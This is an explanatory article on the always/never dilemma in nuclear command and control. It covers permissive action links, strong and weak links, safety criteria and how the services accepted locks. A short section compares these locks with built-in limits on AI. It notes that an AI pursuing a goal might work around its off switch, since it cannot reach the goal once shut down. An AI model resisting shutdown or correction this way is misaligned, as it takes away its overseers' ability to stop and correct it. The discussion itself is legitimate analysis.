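# The always/never dilemma in nuclear command and control, and what it suggests about AI with built-in limits

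## What is the always/never dilemma, and why compare it with AI?

The always/never dilemma is a problem in the command of nuclear weapons. A government wants its nuclear weapons always to work when it gives a valid order and never to work without one, but many steps that serve one of these aims weaken the other. For example, a permissive action link, a coded lock in or on the weapon, stops a rogue officer from arming the warhead, but also stops a loyal officer who never receives the code. The American political scientist Peter Feaver named the dilemma and set it out in his 1992 book *Guarding the Guardians*.

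Scott Sagan, who studied accidents and near-accidents in the American arsenal, took up the phrase a year later in *The Limits of Safety*. In a passage that Milan quotes in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, Sagan wrote that American politicians had wanted commanders to be ready at any time to destroy an enormous variety of Soviet targets, whether the United States struck first or had already suffered a catastrophic attack. They also wanted commanders never to have a serious accident, an accidental detonation or an unauthorized use. Sagan thought it was impossible to do all of this. He concluded that the people given the task did better than anyone should have expected, though worse than the public knew.

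Leaders either have or have not given a valid order, and the weapon either fires or does not. Two of these four outcomes are errors, because the weapon either fires without a valid order or fails to fire when there is one.

| | The weapon fires | The weapon does not fire |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders have given a valid order | Success: the order takes effect | Error: retaliation fails, and an enemy who foresees the failure may feel free to attack |
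| Leaders have given no valid order | Error: an accident, or a use that nobody with authority chose | Success: the normal condition of every arsenal |

"Fires" here covers both launching a weapon and detonating it. The defence-policy site War on the Rocks describes the dilemma in terms of launch, while engineers think about detonation. In a 2010 documentary listed by The President and the Bomb, a website on launch authority, the American weapons laboratory Sandia National Laboratories presents the task as building a weapon that always detonates when authorized and never otherwise. The difference matters for accidents, because if a bomber crashes and its bomb explodes, the "never" requirement has been violated even though nobody tried to launch anything.

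The two errors also differ in timing. A weapon can fail to fire on command only after someone gives the command, whereas an accident can happen even in peacetime. Most strategists think the "always" requirement must nevertheless be met before a crisis, because deterrence (preventing an attack by threatening an unacceptable response) depends on what the adversary expects beforehand. War on the Rocks describes the usual view that the threat is credible only if retaliation looks certain even after a surprise attack.

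In principle, a government could have both at once. Narang (2019), in *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3*, describes the perfect arrangement, in which the weapons stay unusable until the highest political authority decides to use them and become usable at that moment. NC3, short for nuclear command, control and communications, is the people, procedures, sensors and links through which a state orders or withholds the use of its weapons. But an enemy can jam or destroy the links, so leaders have to decide in advance what a crew should be able to do if it loses contact.

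Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, gives an example of a choice in each direction. Leaders can, ahead of time, give lower commanders the ability to fire. This speeds up the response but leaves fewer people to stop a mistake from leading to a detonation. Close oversight of every step guards against unwanted use, but it slows the response and leaves the arsenal more exposed to an enemy first strike.

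Some measures, such as sturdier communications, help on both sides of the dilemma. A president who is sure of reaching the crews has less reason to let them act alone. But Feaver and Geers, in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, judge that networks able to withstand every worst case would be prohibitively expensive, if engineers could build them at all.

### Why nuclear weapons sharpen an old problem

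Any armed force faces a mild form of the dilemma. A sentry may let an attacker through by hesitating or shoot a friend by firing too quickly. Distance made the dilemma harder. Feaver and Geers point out that for centuries naval captains sailed with written orders for when nobody at home could reach them. They say the nuclear case is especially difficult because of the speed of a possible attack, surprise, and a technology so specialized that only certain people could train to use it well.

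Even before either side had many missiles, the American military worried about whether it could respond quickly enough. In the late 1950s the Air Force chief of staff wrote to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's senior officers, about the bombers that stood ready to take off at short notice. He argued that poor early warning, the lack of a quick way to reach a decision and the lack of authority to launch the bombers went a long way towards invalidating the American deterrent (*Memorandum From Chief of Staff, USAF, to the JCS*, published by the U.S. State Department). Ballistic missiles then cut the time for warning and decision to minutes. Michael Hayden, a former director of the CIA, said in 2016 that the resulting American system was built for speed and decisiveness, not for debating the decision. Davis (2019) uses this remark in *What Do We Want From the Nuclear Command and Control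 System* to argue that the country should rethink the system.

Surprise also raises the fear of decapitation, an attack that kills or cuts off the leaders who can order retaliation. Feaver and Geers cite a 1978 study in which the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, said that a president in Washington during an attack could either stay and command the forces until he died or try to escape and survive, but not both. An enemy who believed this might see a first strike on the capital as a way to avoid retaliation altogether.

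The damage from a nuclear strike is also irreversible, and a ballistic missile, unlike a bomber, can't be called back on its way to the target. Armies normally learn to balance boldness and restraint by making mistakes and correcting them, but with nuclear weapons a single mistake in either direction may be too large to learn from.

### Civilian control as a third demand

Feaver and Geers describe the full problem as a trilemma. Besides "always" and "never", American political authorities wanted civilians to control nuclear weapons much more tightly than ordinary ones. This differs from "never" because an authorized use can still happen without a civilian deciding on it. Suppose a president has told a general in advance that he may fire under certain conditions (a practice called pre-delegation), and the general fires when those conditions arise. He had valid authority, but no elected person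 made the decision on the day, and a civilian could easily have decided differently. Feaver and Geers note that officers may feel pressure to use weapons before they lose them, while civilians might rather accept the loss of some forces to keep a war from growing.

In June 1958, President Eisenhower attended a meeting about nuclear air-defence weapons, whose use could threaten allies' territory. He recalled Clausewitz's teaching that war is a political act and that civil authorities must therefore be expected to seek control.

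Strict civilian control can in turn make the original dilemma worse. Department of Defense policy makes the President the sole authority for the use of American nuclear weapons. *Nuclear Command and Civilian Control*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that some people would call this the maximum of civilian control, but questions how secure that control is, given the concessions that presidents may make to military expertise. Also, if only a few people can give the order, an enemy has to kill or isolate only those few to prevent it.

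### Positive and negative control

Specialists call the two sides of the dilemma positive and negative control. Positive control is the assurance that crews will receive a valid order and carry it out. Spare radio links and airborne command posts strengthen it. Negative control is the assurance that nobody will use a weapon by accident or without a valid order. Locks, rules that require two people to act together, and storing warheads apart from missiles all strengthen it.

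In practice, "always" is a probability, and American planners try to measure it. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes, 2026) examines a 2020 instruction from U.S. Strategic Command, which runs American strategic nuclear forces. Hayes's institute obtained the instruction through a freedom-of-information request. It defines the reliability of command procedures as the probability that crews will receive a valid launch message and do everything necessary to commit a weapon. The measure covers the period from the sending of the message to the release of the weapon, including decoding the message, checking that it is genuine and unlocking the warhead. For the radio link between airborne launch-control aircraft and missile silos, testers count 99 per cent connectivity over a year as satisfactory and anything under 96 per cent as unacceptable.

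However, the planners calculate the weapon's reliability separately and leave out the figure for command. Hayes concludes that the overall probability of exercising positive control is unknown, and worries that the published method gives commanders false confidence in how the system would perform in a war.

Anyone who goes on to read American military texts should know that they often use "positive control" differently. In the Cold War the Strategic Air Command, which ran the country's bombers and land-based missiles, gave this name to a procedure for sending bombers towards their targets on warning alone. According to Time's *The Safety Catch On the Deterrent*, crews who reached a set place on the route, the "Fail Safe point", without coded orders to proceed had to turn round and go home. Burr (2010), introducing old Air Force films for the National Security Archive in Washington, treats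 "positive control" and "fail-safe" as two names for this system. The word "positive" here refers to positive assurance that the bombers would not attack on their own, which in Feaver's scheme belongs mostly to negative control. (Mostly, because the procedure also got the bombers off the ground before an enemy could destroy them there.)

The confusion persists in newer documents. In the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication (AFDP) 3-72 Nuclear Operations* (2020), the "Positive control" section covers both responding to an order in time and making sure that the order is authentic. It also lists "positive measures" meant only for prevention, such as keeping a weapon in an accident from producing a nuclear explosion. From here on, positive control means only the "always" side and negative control only the "never" side.

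### Ways to arrange command

Assured retaliation is the ability to strike back even after absorbing a surprise attack. Davis, a former Pentagon official, breaks down what it requires of the leadership. Either the leaders survive long enough to give the order, or they have given authority to others beforehand. If they are to give the order themselves, they can ride out the attack and respond afterwards, or they can choose launch under attack, which means firing after warning of an incoming strike but before it lands. (The Soviet Perimeter system, a means of passing on a launch order after the leadership was lost, was another answer to the same worry.)

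By the mid-1980s, Davis writes, the most credible assessment was that the American system would deliver a devastating reply to a Soviet first strike. The fear was that in an extreme crisis officers would still tell the President to launch under attack, because nobody could be certain that the command system would survive, and because even a working system would hit back with much less if it waited. Davis would now rule out launch under attack except during an extreme alert. He thinks a reply to a surprise nuclear attack could reasonably wait for many hours.

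Feaver also divided command systems into two types. Under assertive command, central leaders keep the ability to use the weapons, and under delegative command, military commanders have it. Ability is different from permission, since a submarine crew may have everything it needs to fire but lack permission. Narang distinguishes the two types by asking what happens when messages from the top stop coming. Under assertive command the force "fails safe" and the weapons stay unused. Under delegative command it "fails deadly", meaning that the people who hold the weapons can still fire them. Narang and Arceneaux both now think this division is too static, because every state has to hand over the ability at some point if it is to use the weapons at all. They prefer to ask when it does so.

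### The comparison with AI

A bounded AI is an AI system that stops at set limits on its goals, scope or authority, and that its principals (the people or institutions it works for) can stop. For example, a military system might be allowed to plan supply routes and reassign trucks, but not to touch weapons or enter other networks, and it would shut down when an officer told it to. Corrigibility is a narrower idea, which means that an AI system does not resist correction or shutdown. Engineers cannot take corrigibility for granted. Even without hostility towards its operators, a system that pursues a goal effectively might work around an off switch because it will not reach the goal once it is off.

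An AI's built-in limits can fail in two similar ways. A limit may stop the system from acting when its principals badly need it to, or it may fail to stop the system from doing something nobody authorized. Like the code for a warhead, a shutdown command has to work for the right people under bad conditions, and an enemy who obtained it could switch the system off.

But a technology can resemble nuclear weapons without posing the always/never dilemma. In 2017, Feaver and Geers compared nuclear weapons with cyber weapons and found the same speed, surprise and specialization. They expected some cyber defences to need automatic responses because the damage comes too fast for human commanders. But they concluded that cyber attacks did not pose the dilemma, since such attacks did not threaten the existence of American society. On their account, the dilemma needs very high stakes as well as short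 deadlines, because leaders accept the risks of loosening control when they believe they could lose everything by failing to act.

Some leaders may come to believe this about AI. A state that fears losing to a rival may see limits on its AI the way it once saw locks on its nuclear weapons, as another thing that could fail when it most needs to act. How the state settled the nuclear question is therefore evidence of how much control it gives up under threat, though it is uncertain how strong that evidence is.

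## How do the locks and safety devices in a nuclear weapon work?

The devices inside an American nuclear weapon do two jobs that people often confuse. Some keep a crash, a fire or a lightning strike from causing a nuclear explosion, which engineers call safety. Others keep people from deliberately using the weapon without authority, which is part of what engineers call use control. Both serve the "never" side of the dilemma, and both work by leaving gaps in the circuits that arm the weapon. Unlike the safety devices, though, the use control devices have to stop a thief who can study the weapon and look for a way in.

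For this reason, only use control depends on a secret. A PAL code stops protecting the weapon as soon as the wrong person learns it. According to *The Unique Signal Concept for Detonation Safety in Nuclear Weapons* (Spray and Cooper, 1992), the signal that opens a safety switch is usually unclassified. It only has to differ from anything an accident might produce.

### What the safety rules require

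Crews kept early nuclear weapons safe by storing the capsule of nuclear material apart from the rest of the bomb and inserting it shortly before use, often in flight. If the aircraft crashed before then, the ordinary explosives might go off, but they could not cause a nuclear explosion. *The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices* (Plummer and Greenwood, 1998) describes how fear of a surprise attack ended this practice, because crews would not have time to assemble a weapon. The practice was also impossible with missiles, since nobody can insert a capsule into a warhead in flight. From the late 1950s, designers sealed the nuclear material inside the weapon at the factory. This helped the "always" side of the dilemma, but it meant that every weapon in storage was complete.

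At first, engineers relied on untested assumptions about how a complete weapon would behave in an accident. Donnell (2011) recalls in *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety* that they expected soldered joints to separate and break the circuit. Later tests showed that wiring and circuit boards behaved unpredictably in accident conditions and could carry electricity towards the circuits that charge the weapon. An accident could also resemble an attack. When a bomber broke up over North Carolina in 1961, its bombs fell much as they would have if the crew had dropped them.

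In March 1968 Carl Walske, who chaired the Pentagon's Military Liaison Committee, put numbers on the problem. He sent them in a letter to the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency then in charge of weapon design. Wolfgang (2012), in *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme*, reprints the wording. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* still gives Walske's two limits, and adds a third:

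- In normal environments, the chance of a premature nuclear detonation must not exceed one in a billion over the lifetime of a weapon.
- In abnormal environments, it must not exceed one in a million per accident or exposure.
- If the weapon's ordinary explosive goes off at a single point, the chance of a nuclear yield above four pounds of TNT must not exceed one in a million.

"Normal" covers everything that planners expect a weapon to go through and still work, from storage to wartime flight. "Abnormal" covers crashes, lightning, fires and bullets, after which the weapon must still be safe but no longer has to work. The first two limits apply only until the weapon receives the signals that enable it, so they don't cover how likely people are to send those signals by mistake.

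An arsenal of 10,000 weapons that only just met the first limit would have about a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing one such detonation over its weapons' lifetimes. Nobody can confirm figures like these by counting failures. Wolfgang, an engineer at Sandia, points out that testing whether a single part fails no more than once in a million times would use up tens or hundreds of thousands of copies, far more than the weapons need. Engineers therefore place two devices one after the other and require each to fail no more than once in a thousand times. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is at most 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million.

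This multiplication is valid only if the two devices fail independently. If one blow or one design flaw could defeat both, the true figure might be closer to one in a thousand. Designers therefore use two different mechanisms that respond to different signals. Plummer and Greenwood, who also worked at Sandia, would have liked the associated parts to be independent too, but say there isn't always room for this inside the weapon.

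### The barrier, the strong links and the weak link

Engineers enclose the parts that can set off the explosion in a space called the exclusion region, whose walls keep out lightning, power surges and other stray energy. This barrier needs a gate to let in the energy that fires the weapon because, as Plummer and Greenwood remark, a perfect barrier would make the weapon perfectly safe but useless.

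That gate is the strong link, a rugged mechanical switch that lets energy through only after it receives a distinctive signal. The signal is a fixed sequence of pulses, often 24, each of which is one of two kinds. Each correct pulse moves the mechanism forward one position. A single wrong pulse jams it in the safe position, and no later pulse can advance or reset it. Spray and Cooper compare this to a maze in which nobody can walk backwards, so one wrong turn ends the attempt.

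There are 2^24, or about 16.8 million, possible sequences of 24 two-way steps, so an accident that produced pulses purely at random would have about a 1 in 17 million chance of hitting the right one. But accidents don't produce purely random pulses. The layout of a cable or circuit board can make some patterns more likely than others, and a damaged wire might send the same pulse again and again. Engineers therefore choose sequences that these non-random sources would be even less likely to produce than a random source would.

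Each weapon with this design normally has two strong links, which ask for different evidence:

1. The intent strong link needs a signal that a person enters. Designers may not store this signal in the weapon, where a fault could release it.
2. The trajectory strong link needs evidence of the right kind of flight. Sensors in a missile warhead, for instance, look for the expected pattern of acceleration.

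A bomb that falls out of a disintegrating aircraft might satisfy the second requirement, but nobody has entered the signal for the first.

No barrier or switch can survive every fire, so the design has a third element, the weak link. This is a part that the weapon can't work without and that fails early under stress, often the capacitor that stores energy for the detonators. Engineers build it from materials with a low melting point, so that burning jet fuel permanently disables it while the barrier and the strong links still work.

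In a fire, the weak link must fail before the strong links do. Wolfgang calls this the "thermal race" and compares it to a race between a steel padlock and an ice cream bar. Wolfgang imagines a transport accident in which a power line falls on a warhead. If there is no fire, the weak link still works, so only the two strong links protect the weapon. If spilled fuel also catches fire, the strong links will eventually soften, and engineers can no longer count on them to hold. By then the weak link has melted, so even if current gets through the barrier, the weapon can't use it. If the strong links failed first, electricity could reach a weapon that still worked. The weak link's failure also has to be permanent, because a weak link that recovered as it cooled would bring the danger back.

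With this approach, engineers don't have to predict every possible accident. They only need to be sure of the order in which a few parts will fail, which they can base on basic properties such as melting points. But in first-generation designs from the 1970s, the capacitor wasn't always close to the strong link, so a local hot spot could damage the strong link before the capacitor failed. Designers now try to put the two side by side so that they are exposed to the same heat.

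A weak link compromises "always" only after a serious accident, a case in which the military has already agreed that the weapon need not work. Elsewhere, safety and readiness did conflict. In *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, Stevens (2001) describes bombs kept ready for NATO missions on ageing F-4 aircraft, which had no equipment to send the intent signal in flight. Stevens, a safety engineer at Sandia, wanted the ground crew to send the signal as late as possible before take-off, when they entered the PAL code. The Air Force instead bypassed the strong link when it loaded the bombs, and kept them on alert with only one of their two safety features working.

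In 1998, Plummer and Greenwood reported that the oldest weapons in the arsenal had no strong links of this kind and no space for them in their firing systems. The Department of Defense says that all American warheads meet the numerical criteria, but that not every type has every safety feature. For instance, some designs can't fit an explosive that is much harder to set off by accident, because it is heavier and bulkier.

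### From combination locks to coded switches

Safety devices do little to stop an officer who has the whole weapon, the aircraft that carries it and the manual. He can supply the intent signal and then fly the mission, which produces the expected trajectory. Stopping him requires a lock whose code he doesn't have.

The permissive action link (PAL) grew out of a safety problem. Soldiers carry a nuclear demolition charge to its target and set a timer, so there is no flight for sensors to detect. According to Stevens, the Sandia engineer Don Wilkes had invented a switch for such cases, which worked when it received a coded series of pulses from outside the weapon. Harold Agnew of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory heard about it in 1960. That December he toured with a congressional committee worried about the custody of American weapons, and on his return he realized that the same switch could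 keep a weapon unusable until somebody supplied a code. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered PALs for the nuclear weapons assigned to NATO.

Sandia nevertheless insisted on separate hardware for safety and use control, which Stevens explains by timing. Both kinds of device are gaps in the arming circuit that must close before the weapon can fire. The safety gap should close as late as possible, once the weapon is irrevocably committed to its target, while the use-control gap should close as soon as practical after a valid order, so that the weapon is ready. A single switch would have to compromise between the two.

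The earliest locks were mechanical combination locks. The Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Principles of Nuclear Weapons Security and Safety* (1997), an online reference page, lists the coded switches that followed. The last column of the table shows the chance that five different codes, tried at random, will include the right one.

| Category | Type of switch | Code length | Response to wrong codes | Chance in five tries |
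|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Electromechanical | 4 digits | No limit listed | 1 in 2,000 |
| B | Crews can operate it on the ground or from the aircraft | 4 digits | Later versions lock until reset | 1 in 2,000 |
| C | Single code | 6 digits | Locks after a limited number of tries | 1 in 200,000 |
| D | Multiple codes | 6 digits | Locks after a limited number of tries | 1 in 200,000 |
| F | Multiple codes | 12 digits | Locks after a limited number of tries | 1 in 200 billion |

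The odds of guessing the code are the number of tries divided by the number of possible codes. Four digits allow 10,000 codes, so five tries give a chance of 5/10,000. (Five is an illustration, because the archive doesn't give the actual limit.) Without a limit, a short code would offer little protection. A person entering one code every ten seconds could try all the four-digit codes in about 28 hours and all the six-digit ones in about 116 days. Trying all the twelve-digit codes would take more than 300,000 years, so at that length the limit hardly matters against guessing by hand.

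These figures assume that only one code will open the lock. If ten different six-digit codes could open the same weapon, the chance in five tries would rise to about 1 in 20,000. The odds also rise if two officers each hold half of a six-digit code. A disloyal officer would then have only three digits left to guess, and five tries would give him a 1 in 200 chance. Splitting a twelve-digit code instead would bring his chance back down to 1 in 200,000. The textbook chapter *Nuclear Command and Control* mentions another solution, in which each person holds a number and the two numbers add up to the code, so that neither holds any of its actual digits.

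Codes can't just be made longer, however, because a crew under fire might mistype a valid one, which would be a failure on the "always" side. According to the same chapter, the weapons laboratories found passwords of more than twelve digits unusable under battlefield conditions.

A thief might also try to bypass the lock without the code, and the Department of Defense describes two features that guard against this. An active protection system automatically damages or destroys critical components when it detects an attempt to reach them. A command disablement system lets a person make the warhead inoperable without an explosion. Neither is present on every weapon. In both cases, the defender gives up a usable weapon to keep anyone else from using it.

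Official descriptions of PALs are fairly modest. The Department of State's *Control Systems and Combination Locks* (1975) defines them as supplements to the administrative controls on nuclear weapons. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) says they "delay" deliberate unauthorized acts. Even a delay helps, because it gives guards time to recover a stolen weapon.

### What outsiders can only infer

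Published sources describe what PALs do in much more detail than how they work. Steven Bellovin, a computer-security researcher who has never held a security clearance, tried to work out the mechanism from open literature and freedom-of-information requests. In his slides for a talk, *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (2004), he suggested that a PAL interrupts the high-voltage path to the detonators. He guessed that the first models used rotors like those in Second World War cipher machines, and that a microprocessor controls the switches in newer ones. He also considered whether the code might decrypt timing information that the weapon needs for detonation, but found no published evidence for this. He concluded that he still knew nothing definite about how PALs work.

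Stevens's history supports the general idea, since it describes PALs as switches that leave a gap in the arming circuits. Bellovin also suggests that a PAL might control one of the strong links, but this fits less well with Stevens's account, which says that Sandia didn't let safety and use control share hardware. Bellovin's slides say that a weapon disables itself permanently after too many wrong codes, while the Nuclear Weapon Archive describes a lockout. Both may be right about different models.

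### The warhead's lock and the missile's launch code

A PAL also differs from the code that enables a missile to launch. The 1996 Department of Defense manual lists the PAL as a feature of the warhead. It separately describes a Positive Enable System, which requires a code before an intercontinental missile can leave its silo, and a Code Enable System for bombs and cruise missiles. The launch crew receives the missile's code from outside only after the President has authorized the strike.

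A lock's location determines what it protects against. Bellovin (2004) points out in *The secret code is 00000000* that someone who took a warhead off its missile would leave the launch control behind, while a PAL would go with the warhead. But a PAL doesn't prevent a missile from being launched. A crew that got past the launch controls could launch a missile whose warhead was still locked, and the country in its path would see an attack coming. Bellovin wrote his note because he thought a well-known claim about the codes for Minuteman missiles confused the two kinds of lock.

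The code that the President carries is separate from both of these. It identifies the President and shows that the order is genuine. According to Bellovin's slides, air bases keep the PAL codes in encrypted form.

### What a lock cannot do

A PAL checks only whether the code is correct. It opens equally for a president who is answering a real attack, a president who has believed a false alarm, and a thief who has stolen the code. The people who give an order and pass it on have to judge whether it is wise or lawful. Once someone enters the code, the lock no longer restrains anyone who has the weapon. The weapon may stay unlocked for a long time before it is fully armed, because the military wants the lock opened soon after the order but the last safety switch closed only near the end of the sequence.

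The lock also adds a way for the weapon to fail, because the code may never reach a loyal crew. The chapter *Nuclear Command and Control* reports that from the late 1970s Americans worried about a Soviet decapitation strike that would leave the arsenal intact but useless.

One answer is to let several people recover the code together. In 1979 Blakley and Shamir independently found a mathematical way to do this, called secret sharing. In a simple version, the code is the point where a straight line crosses an axis on a graph, and each member of a cabinet receives a different point on that line. A minister with one point learns nothing about the code, because lines through that point can cross the axis anywhere. Any two ministers can combine their points to draw the line and read off the code.

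If any two of ten ministers could unlock the weapons, an enemy would have to kill or isolate nine of them to prevent use of the code. But any of the 45 possible pairs might also unlock the weapons by mistake or without authority.

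## Did the armed services accept the locks?

Officers who might have to fire nuclear weapons saw a PAL as one more thing that could keep them from carrying out a valid order. The American services resisted the locks at first, accepted them in Europe because President Kennedy ordered it, and then found some advantage in having them there. They held out longer elsewhere. The Navy's missile submarines had no coded locks until the late 1990s. A former launch officer says the code for the Air Force's main land-based missile was all zeros until 1977, so every crew knew it.

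### American weapons in allied hands

In early 1960, as Stevens recalls, new agreements and changes in American law let the United States deploy nuclear weapons more widely in Europe, including at its allies' bases. Allied crews would deliver some of these weapons, but American soldiers were supposed to keep custody of them until the President released them. That December Agnew and the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the nuclear programme for Congress, made their tour to see how this arrangement worked. In the usual account, they found an allied aircraft on alert with a foreign pilot in the cockpit and usable nuclear weapons on board. The only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. The sentry said he would shoot the pilot if he suddenly tried to take off, and Agnew told him to shoot the bomb instead.

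The idea of a lock was already two years old. Fred Iklé's *On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation* (1958) had proposed locks on the weapons themselves and wider use of sensors that detect the conditions of a real attack. The study was written for the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the Air Force. According to Stevens, the Livermore weapons laboratory started research partly in connection with this work, but only the committee's complaints made the matter urgent.

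Kennedy and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, stopped sending weapons to the allies until plans for PALs were under way, according to the National Security Archive. Kennedy wondered whether American control of the weapons already in allied countries "actually conformed to law". The Italian government wanted a say in the use of any nuclear weapon on its territory. Bellovin adds that Congress worried about political instability in France, and that West German access to nuclear weapons was extremely threatening to the Soviet Union less than twenty years after the Second World War.

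### Wiesner's options and Kennedy's order

Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, set out the choices on 29 May 1962 in a memorandum attached to the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962). He began with what a lock might be for, and listed four aims in order of technical difficulty:

1. Protecting the weapons from a single "psychotic" individual.
2. Meeting the legal and political requirements of American control.
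3. Preventing unauthorized use by American or allied forces in a tense period or in combat.
4. Making the weapons useless to an organized group or foreign power that seized them.

Wiesner thought existing measures already met the first aim at least in part. Nobody could yet fully achieve the fourth, because it required a weapon that would destroy itself if someone tried to bypass the lock. He asked how quickly the best available equipment could go into the weapons, rather than designing for one aim.

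That equipment was fairly crude. Most aircraft bombs and the warheads of longer-range missiles would get an electromechanical lock that needed a preset number. Some bombs couldn't easily take one, so for the time being they would get a mechanical combination lock over the socket for an arming plug, which the weapon needed to work. Crews would keep the plugs for these bombs, and for short-range missiles and artillery shells, in safes that could destroy their contents. Wiesner had no hardware to offer for the Davy Crockett, a very small battlefield weapon likely to be deployed far forward.

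The Atomic Energy Commission costed five programmes, shown here with rounded totals.

| Alternative | Weapons that would get locks | Expected completion | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Warheads for Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy, and bombs for allied aircraft on quick-reaction alert | June 1963 | $3 million |
| II | All weapons for allied forces, except those for British systems based in Britain | October 1963 | $8 million |
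| III | All weapons for allied forces, British ones included | December 1963 | $10 million |
| IV | The same, plus weapons of American forces committed to NATO, except those based in Britain | March 1964 | $15 million |
| V | The same, plus American weapons based in Britain and on carriers in European waters | August 1964 | $23 million |

On 6 June Kennedy chose the fifth option. Locking every weapon meant for allied forces would have cost about $10 million, so more than half of the money paid for locks on weapons in American hands. He also told the Atomic Energy Commission to urgently study more advanced locks, and asked the Secretary of Defense for an installation schedule.

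Bellovin argues that PALs had nothing to do with America's own launch officers, and that Kennedy could never have won Congress's support for them as a check on American generals. That seems right for the crews of long-range missiles in the United States, whom the order left out. It fits American units in Europe less well, because Wiesner included American forces alongside allied ones in his third aim, and Bellovin himself mentions the fear that a junior officer about to be overrun might fire out of desperation.

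Wiesner also tried to make the locks easy to accept. He wrote that any level of command could hold the numbers, even the American custodian beside the weapon. If necessary, headquarters could release the numbers to the field, and the weapons would be as ready as they had been without locks.

### What the services objected to

Some objectors thought nothing needed fixing. Three high-level committees examined the question in 1961 and early 1962, and Stevens recalls that some of their studies recommended no hardware because they considered guards and other security enough. Earl Partridge, a retired general, led one of the committees. According to OpEdNews' *The U.S. Nuclear Presence*, a reprint of a National Security Archive collection, Partridge found the safeguards adequate for weapons under American control but wanted steps to stop anyone from seizing the weapons assigned to allies. He also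 noted that permissive links would strengthen control.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff objected to the locks by citing the always/never dilemma itself. They argued that no single device could increase both safety and readiness, and that the weapons in Europe were safe enough given what they had to be ready to do.

The most serious practical worry was that the code might not arrive. Wiesner conceded that a weapon would not work if higher headquarters failed to send its number, but he called this a problem of communication and management. In the simplest arrangement, headquarters could send the number wherever it could send an order to fire, and if it had any control at all, it could presumably send that order. This answer is good if nobody may fire without a fresh order, but much weaker if a commander already has authority to fire when he loses contact, as some American commanders did. The lock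 would then stop him from doing what the President had authorized.

Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, ordered a study of whether the messages would get through. Three months after Kennedy's order, the Joint Staff briefed Bundy on its progress. General Lyman Lemnitzer sent him the scripts, *Joint Chiefs of Staff Briefing NATO Nuclear Capabilities and Problem Areas* (1962), which list "Permissive Devices" under problem areas. Planners were tracing the communication links from each nuclear weapon site to the American headquarters in Europe. The headquarters was also sending unannounced practice release messages down the ordinary chain of command to find out what went wrong.

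The equipment also caused trouble. The first electromechanical locks had to be opened on the ground before the aircraft or missile left, which added a step to a quick launch. A demonstration set with its control boxes and batteries weighed about 25 pounds, and the batteries and chargers began to fail in the field. Sandia sent two engineers to Europe to work on the problem. Stevens credits them with calming some of the "extreme resentment" among military people, who had to make the new equipment work.

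Some of that resentment came from pride. Sandia first called its device a "Prescribed Action Link", but the services insisted on "Permissive". Stevens considers the change subtle but critical, because civilians and officers were arguing at the time about who should control the weapons. A similar quarrel had already broken out over the sensors that keep a warhead from arming outside its normal flight. Engineers nicknamed them "goofproofers", and someone bluntly told a Sandia manager that the Air Force had no "goof-off" personnel. Coded locks could offend more than the sensors, because they suggested that an officer might disobey, not just that a crew might make a mistake.

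### Why some commanders came round

The locks also let commanders have something they wanted, small nuclear weapons with the forward units. Bellovin explains that NATO could not hold the West German frontier against a massive armoured invasion with conventional forces, but no government could admit that the real plan was to fall back. The Pentagon therefore wanted the weapons with those units, where Soviet troops were most likely to overrun them.

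If weapons without locks were moved forward, an enemy might capture a usable bomb, or a frightened lieutenant might fire one. Keeping them in a few guarded depots avoided both dangers, but a few strikes could destroy them all. A lock let a general spread the weapons out in a crisis and still withhold the ability to use them. More weapons would then survive the first hours of a war, so a device for negative control also helped positive control. This argument eventually persuaded much of the military.

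This bargain depends, though, on the code arriving in time and on having somewhere safer to move the weapons. Commanders could not disperse missiles in silos, and submarines were already dispersed, so neither force stood to gain much.

### The slow spread

Wiesner's largest programme was due to finish in August 1964. The National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) put the work ahead of nearly everything else. But delays had already left the Jupiter missiles in Turkey without locks during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, though even the smallest programme would have covered them. The Turks controlled the missiles but not the warheads. On Kennedy's orders, the Joint Chiefs told the American commander in Turkey to destroy the missiles rather than let anyone launch them without the President's explicit permission.

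Twelve years after Kennedy's order, PALs were still not installed on all the weapons it covered. In 1974 two NATO members fought each other, almost certainly Greece and Turkey, which clashed over Cyprus that summer. The Secretary of Defense then learned that many American tactical nuclear weapons, the shorter-range ones meant for the battlefield, still had no PALs, and that some military commanders in the two countries wanted those weapons. Finishing the installation took two more years. Even in 1981, about half of the American nuclear weapons in Europe had only mechanical locks, the kind Wiesner had proposed as a stopgap.

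Missile submarines stayed outside the programme. The Navy argued that no foreign soldiers had custody of its missiles and that a thief would have to capture a submarine at sea. It also pointed to the difficulty of sending an unlock code to a submerged submarine. The radio signal that penetrates deepest carries only about one bit a minute, so a six-digit code, which contains about 20 bits, would take some twenty minutes to send. Faster signals exist, but a submarine has to come up or trail an aerial near the surface to receive them. The fleet's main purpose was to survive a surprise attack and retaliate, and a locked fleet might have been unable to retaliate if an enemy had destroyed the transmitters.

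The Navy relied on people instead of locks. A launch required several different keys, announcements over the ship's loudspeakers and the participation of most of the crew, so a captain could not easily launch alone or in secret. This made a conspiracy difficult, but nothing physically stopped a crew that agreed to fire, whether it was conspiring or believed a false order.

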